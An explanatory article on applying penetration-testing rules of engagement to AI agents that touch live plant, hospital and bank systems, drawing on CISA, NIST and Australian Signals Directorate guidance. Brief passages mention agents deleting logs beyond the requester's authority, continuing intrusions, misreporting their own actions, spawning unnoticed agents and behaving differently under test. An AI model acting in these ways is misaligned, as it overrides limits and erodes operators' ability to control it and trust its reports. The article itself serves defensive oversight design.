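US law makes manufacturers of medical devices responsible for much of the testing. Since 2023, to sell a new device that can connect to the internet, they have had to show the FDA how they will find and fix its vulnerabilities. The FDA also recommends that they submit the results of penetration tests. This testing happens before a patient depends on the device, but it can't cover every hospital's network. GE's patient monitors, for example, restarted because of network congestion, a problem that testing a single monitor might never have revealed.

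For devices already in use, Rapid7 advises testing during scheduled maintenance, with no patient connected, which is similar to NIST's advice on planned outages. But a ward has no equivalent of a plant-wide shutdown. An infusion pump may be free for an hour and then go to a new patient, so the tester needs to schedule the test and then confirm with the ward, just before starting, that the pump is still free.

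### Attack tests on live banks

EU financial rules take nearly the opposite approach. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some financial institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers. The definition in the European Commission (2025) regulation refers to tests of an institution's "critical live production systems." Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) says the requirements are uniform and bind the institutions that authorities designate.

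These institutions normally have to run a test at least every three years. According to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers' report is due four weeks after it ends. Attackers and defenders then review the attack together.

Most employees don't know about the test, because one of its purposes is to find out whether they notice an attack. A small control team inside the institution manages it. The European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) requires this team to assess the risks to live systems and the wider financial system in advance, and to review them throughout the test. The team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens to damage assets or disrupt critical services.

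A chemical plant could not safely keep such a test secret from its operators. If a bank's payment system slows down, the control team can tell the technicians that it is a test and call off the attackers. But an operator who sees a reactor's temperature jump may open a valve within seconds, before anyone can explain that it is a test. Banks can also often restore data from a second data center, whereas a chemical plant rarely has a spare reactor. The EU rules show that regulators consider live testing worth the risk for banks, but they are not evidence that it would be safe elsewhere.

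### Six common duties

Despite these differences, the same duties appear in many of the rules and in ordinary rules of engagement:

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Write down the scope | EU authorities must validate which of a bank's functions a test covers |
| Get consent from whoever runs the process | NIST wants an official who understands the facility's hazards to approve connections to OT |
| Have operators present and ready to take over | NIST puts operators on the assessment team |
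| Agree on when to stop | The leader of a bank's control team can suspend the test |
| Keep a contact line open | NIST recommends a list of whom to call in an incident, and backup phone or radio links |
| Report the results | NIST wants risks reported to the people who run the plant as well as to managers |

### Official guidance on AI

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, CISA among them, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether operational technology needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

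CISA and its partners expect different kinds of AI in different parts of a plant. Small predictive models may run on or near the controllers, for example to detect unusual readings. Language models typically belong on the business network, where they can work on data exported from the plant. Because language models can produce plausible but false information, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions."

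The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and ensuring that every process can return to ordinary automation or manual control. They also prefer that the plant send data out to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection into the plant. An agent that has only exported data can't crash a controller with a query, but it also can't see any other plant data, so someone will eventually want to give it more access.

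One of the document's examples, a fictional plan for predicting generator failures, is less careful. It limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth, which protects the network but not the devices on it. A slow controller could fail long before traffic reached that level.

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on agents that it had written with five other agencies. The document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out most work on a live controller. But the agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, and much of their advice concerns agents with more power than these limits would allow.

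The 2026 document is mainly about office systems and refers readers to the earlier principles for OT. Its worked examples involve purchasing, customer support and software updates, and none involves a factory or a patient. Hospitals count as critical infrastructure in the United States, so the advice applies to them, but they have to work out for themselves how to apply it to devices such as infusion pumps. Both documents are advice, and the 2025 one states that it imposes no requirements.

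### Permission is not consent

A written scope is the easiest of the six duties to apply to an agent, because software can turn it into a list of permitted addresses and operations and block everything else. Consent is harder to apply, because the administrator who gives an agent an account decides what it can do, but the person running the process may never have agreed to any particular action.

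In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company lets an agent write to files on all its devices so that the agent can install updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account allows it to, even though the employee has no authority to request this.

Consent can also expire without malice when conditions change. Suppose an engineer agrees at 9:00 that an agent may query the controller of a standby pump. At 11:00 the main pump fails and the standby takes over. The agent's account still works and the controller is still on its list of allowed systems, but the engineer would no longer agree to the queries.

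The agencies recommend checking permission at every request, because an approval given when the agent started may be out of date. In this example, the check would help only if the software doing it had current data on which pump was running. A simpler solution is for the operator to grant access for a short period, such as 30 minutes, with the option to withdraw it at any time.

Sometimes one person's consent isn't enough. Stouffer and colleagues note that connecting operational technology (OT) to another part of the network may require approval from two officials, one for each side. An agent that works in both the office and the plant also needs approval from both sides. In a hospital, the IT department can approve a scan of a pump, but only the staff caring for the patient know whether the pump can be spared.

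Some controllers have a key switch on the front. NIST recommends leaving it in the "run" position unless someone is programming the device. Where that position blocks remote programming, a person has to turn the key at the machine before an agent can change the program. The switch doesn't stop an agent from sending queries.

### Someone has to be there

An agent can't stand beside the machine, so it won't hear a pump start to rattle and can't pull a person away from a robot arm. If the rules call for operators to be present, people have to be there while the agent works, so it can't do its riskiest jobs overnight in an empty plant. This duty matters no less when the tester is software, though a company that bought the agent to save labor may be tempted to skip it.

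At remote sites nobody may be nearby, so Stouffer and colleagues suggest that alarms allow for response time. If a technician needs 20 minutes to reach a pumping station whose temperature can rise by half a degree a minute, the alarm has to go off at least 10 degrees below the danger point. An agent working on that station needs the same margin. If the station normally runs only 5 degrees below the danger point, the technician should be on site before the agent starts.

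The operator also has to be able to take over. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Someone who hasn't run the process by hand for two years may not be ready to take over, even if they are in the control room. Regular practice would help, but it takes time and is harder to justify the longer the AI works well.

### Approving thousands of steps

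A common answer to all these problems is to have a person approve what the agent does. Suppose the agent takes 3,000 steps an hour and a careful check takes two minutes. One person can then check 30 steps an hour, or 1% of the total, so checking every step would take 100 people.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should choose which steps need approval. They should consider each action's possible impact, its likelihood and whether anyone could reverse it. Examples of actions that need approval include resetting a system and deleting critical records. In a plant, the choice has to depend on the device as well as the action. Rapid7's test controllers stopped after a query that seemed as harmless as a request for a firmware version, which operators would probably not think needed approval. Reading from an untested controller therefore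 needs approval, even though the same read from an office server may not.

Rare dangers are also hard to notice. If one request in 500 is dangerous, a person who checks 30 an hour will see a dangerous one about every 17 hours. By then they will have approved hundreds of harmless requests and may have stopped reading closely.

For moderate risks, the agencies suggest that several agents approve an action together, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. If two agents each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But two copies of the same model with the same information may well miss the same actions, in which case the second copy adds almost no protection. For example, neither copy will object to a query if neither knows that the relay is fragile.

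It usually makes more sense for a person to approve a plan than to approve each message. For example, an engineer might let an agent read the firmware version of 12 named controllers, one at a time, using a query that the plant has already tested on that model. The plan would include a time window and the conditions for stopping. The engineer can spend 20 minutes on this decision, and software can then enforce the plan. The agent must ask again if anything in the plan changes. Traditional rules of engagement are very similar, since they don't require the client to approve every message a tester sends.

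### Stopping, calling and reporting

In a bank's test, someone outside the attacking team has the power to suspend the attack. It makes sense for someone other than the agent to have that power too, because an agent may find reasons to continue, as Anthropic's models did during their intrusions. The 2026 guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. Stopping also has to be safe for the process. NIST recommends having a way to disconnect remote access without disturbing the plant, and training staff to use it.

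A contact line must let the agent and the control room reach each other. An agent can easily send a message, but somebody in the control room has to read it, and the agent should wait if nobody answers. A human tester who gets a call saying that a pump has tripped will stop typing, but an agent may not read a new message until it has finished a series of actions. The operator therefore needs a control that interrupts the agent immediately.

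An agent's report of its own actions can be wrong, as Li's tests showed. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems and preventing agents from writing to the logs. CISA adds that logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. This may be difficult on control systems, where Stouffer and colleagues say several people often share one account.

### Who is responsible

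The 2025 principles state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the protection of people and property from equipment that fails. Suppose, though, that one agent chooses a controller, another writes the query, a third sends it, and the controller stops. The plant may have bought the agents from one company and the controller from another, and hired a third company to connect them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that scattered logs and opaque reasoning can make it hard to tell which decision caused such an error.

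Both documents tell organizations to assign responsibility in advance, but neither specifies how the companies should share it, which is a matter for contracts and the law. The operator who clicked "approve" is the easiest person to blame, but that would be unfair if the operator had two minutes to decide, no way to test the query and a manager who complained about every refusal. An operator who is held responsible for an approval needs enough information to judge it and real freedom to refuse.

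### Do agents need new rules?

There is a good case that the existing rules are enough. The 2026 guidance argues that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems that face many of the same threats as other software, and that organizations should manage them within their existing security frameworks. The duties also don't depend on who does the work. A ping sweep is as dangerous from an agent as from a consultant, and NIST's advice to wait for an outage would help with both. Many of the known accidents happened because somebody neglected a familiar precaution. Replit, for example, had not kept its development agent away from production data.

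New rules would also take years. Virtual machines have been common in offices for about two decades, but NERC asked for approval of its virtualization standards only in July 2024, and they will take effect in 2028. If a standard for today's agents took as long, the systems it covers might no longer be in use when it took effect.

However, the same 2026 guidance acknowledges that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. An agent may start other agents without its operators noticing, and it can work faster than people can monitor it. It may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so a good assessment result is weaker evidence of how it will work later than a human contractor's record would be. CISA and its partners also point out that existing AI standards are mostly for office systems.

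People write rules of engagement for tests, so they may not think to write any for an agent that is compiling an inventory or investigating a slow pump. NIST's advice on continuous monitoring partly covers such work, since it requires input from OT staff and prohibits monitoring from interfering with the plant. But an agent's ordinary queries during a repair could easily fall outside any formal assessment.

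The six duties seem sound, so this gap probably matters more than the lack of a special standard for AI. A plant could close the gap without waiting for regulators by applying the duties whenever an agent contacts live equipment, even for a single read. For routine work, one approved plan could cover months of identical queries to devices that have already handled them safely. The agent would need new consent to use a different query or contact a different kind of device.
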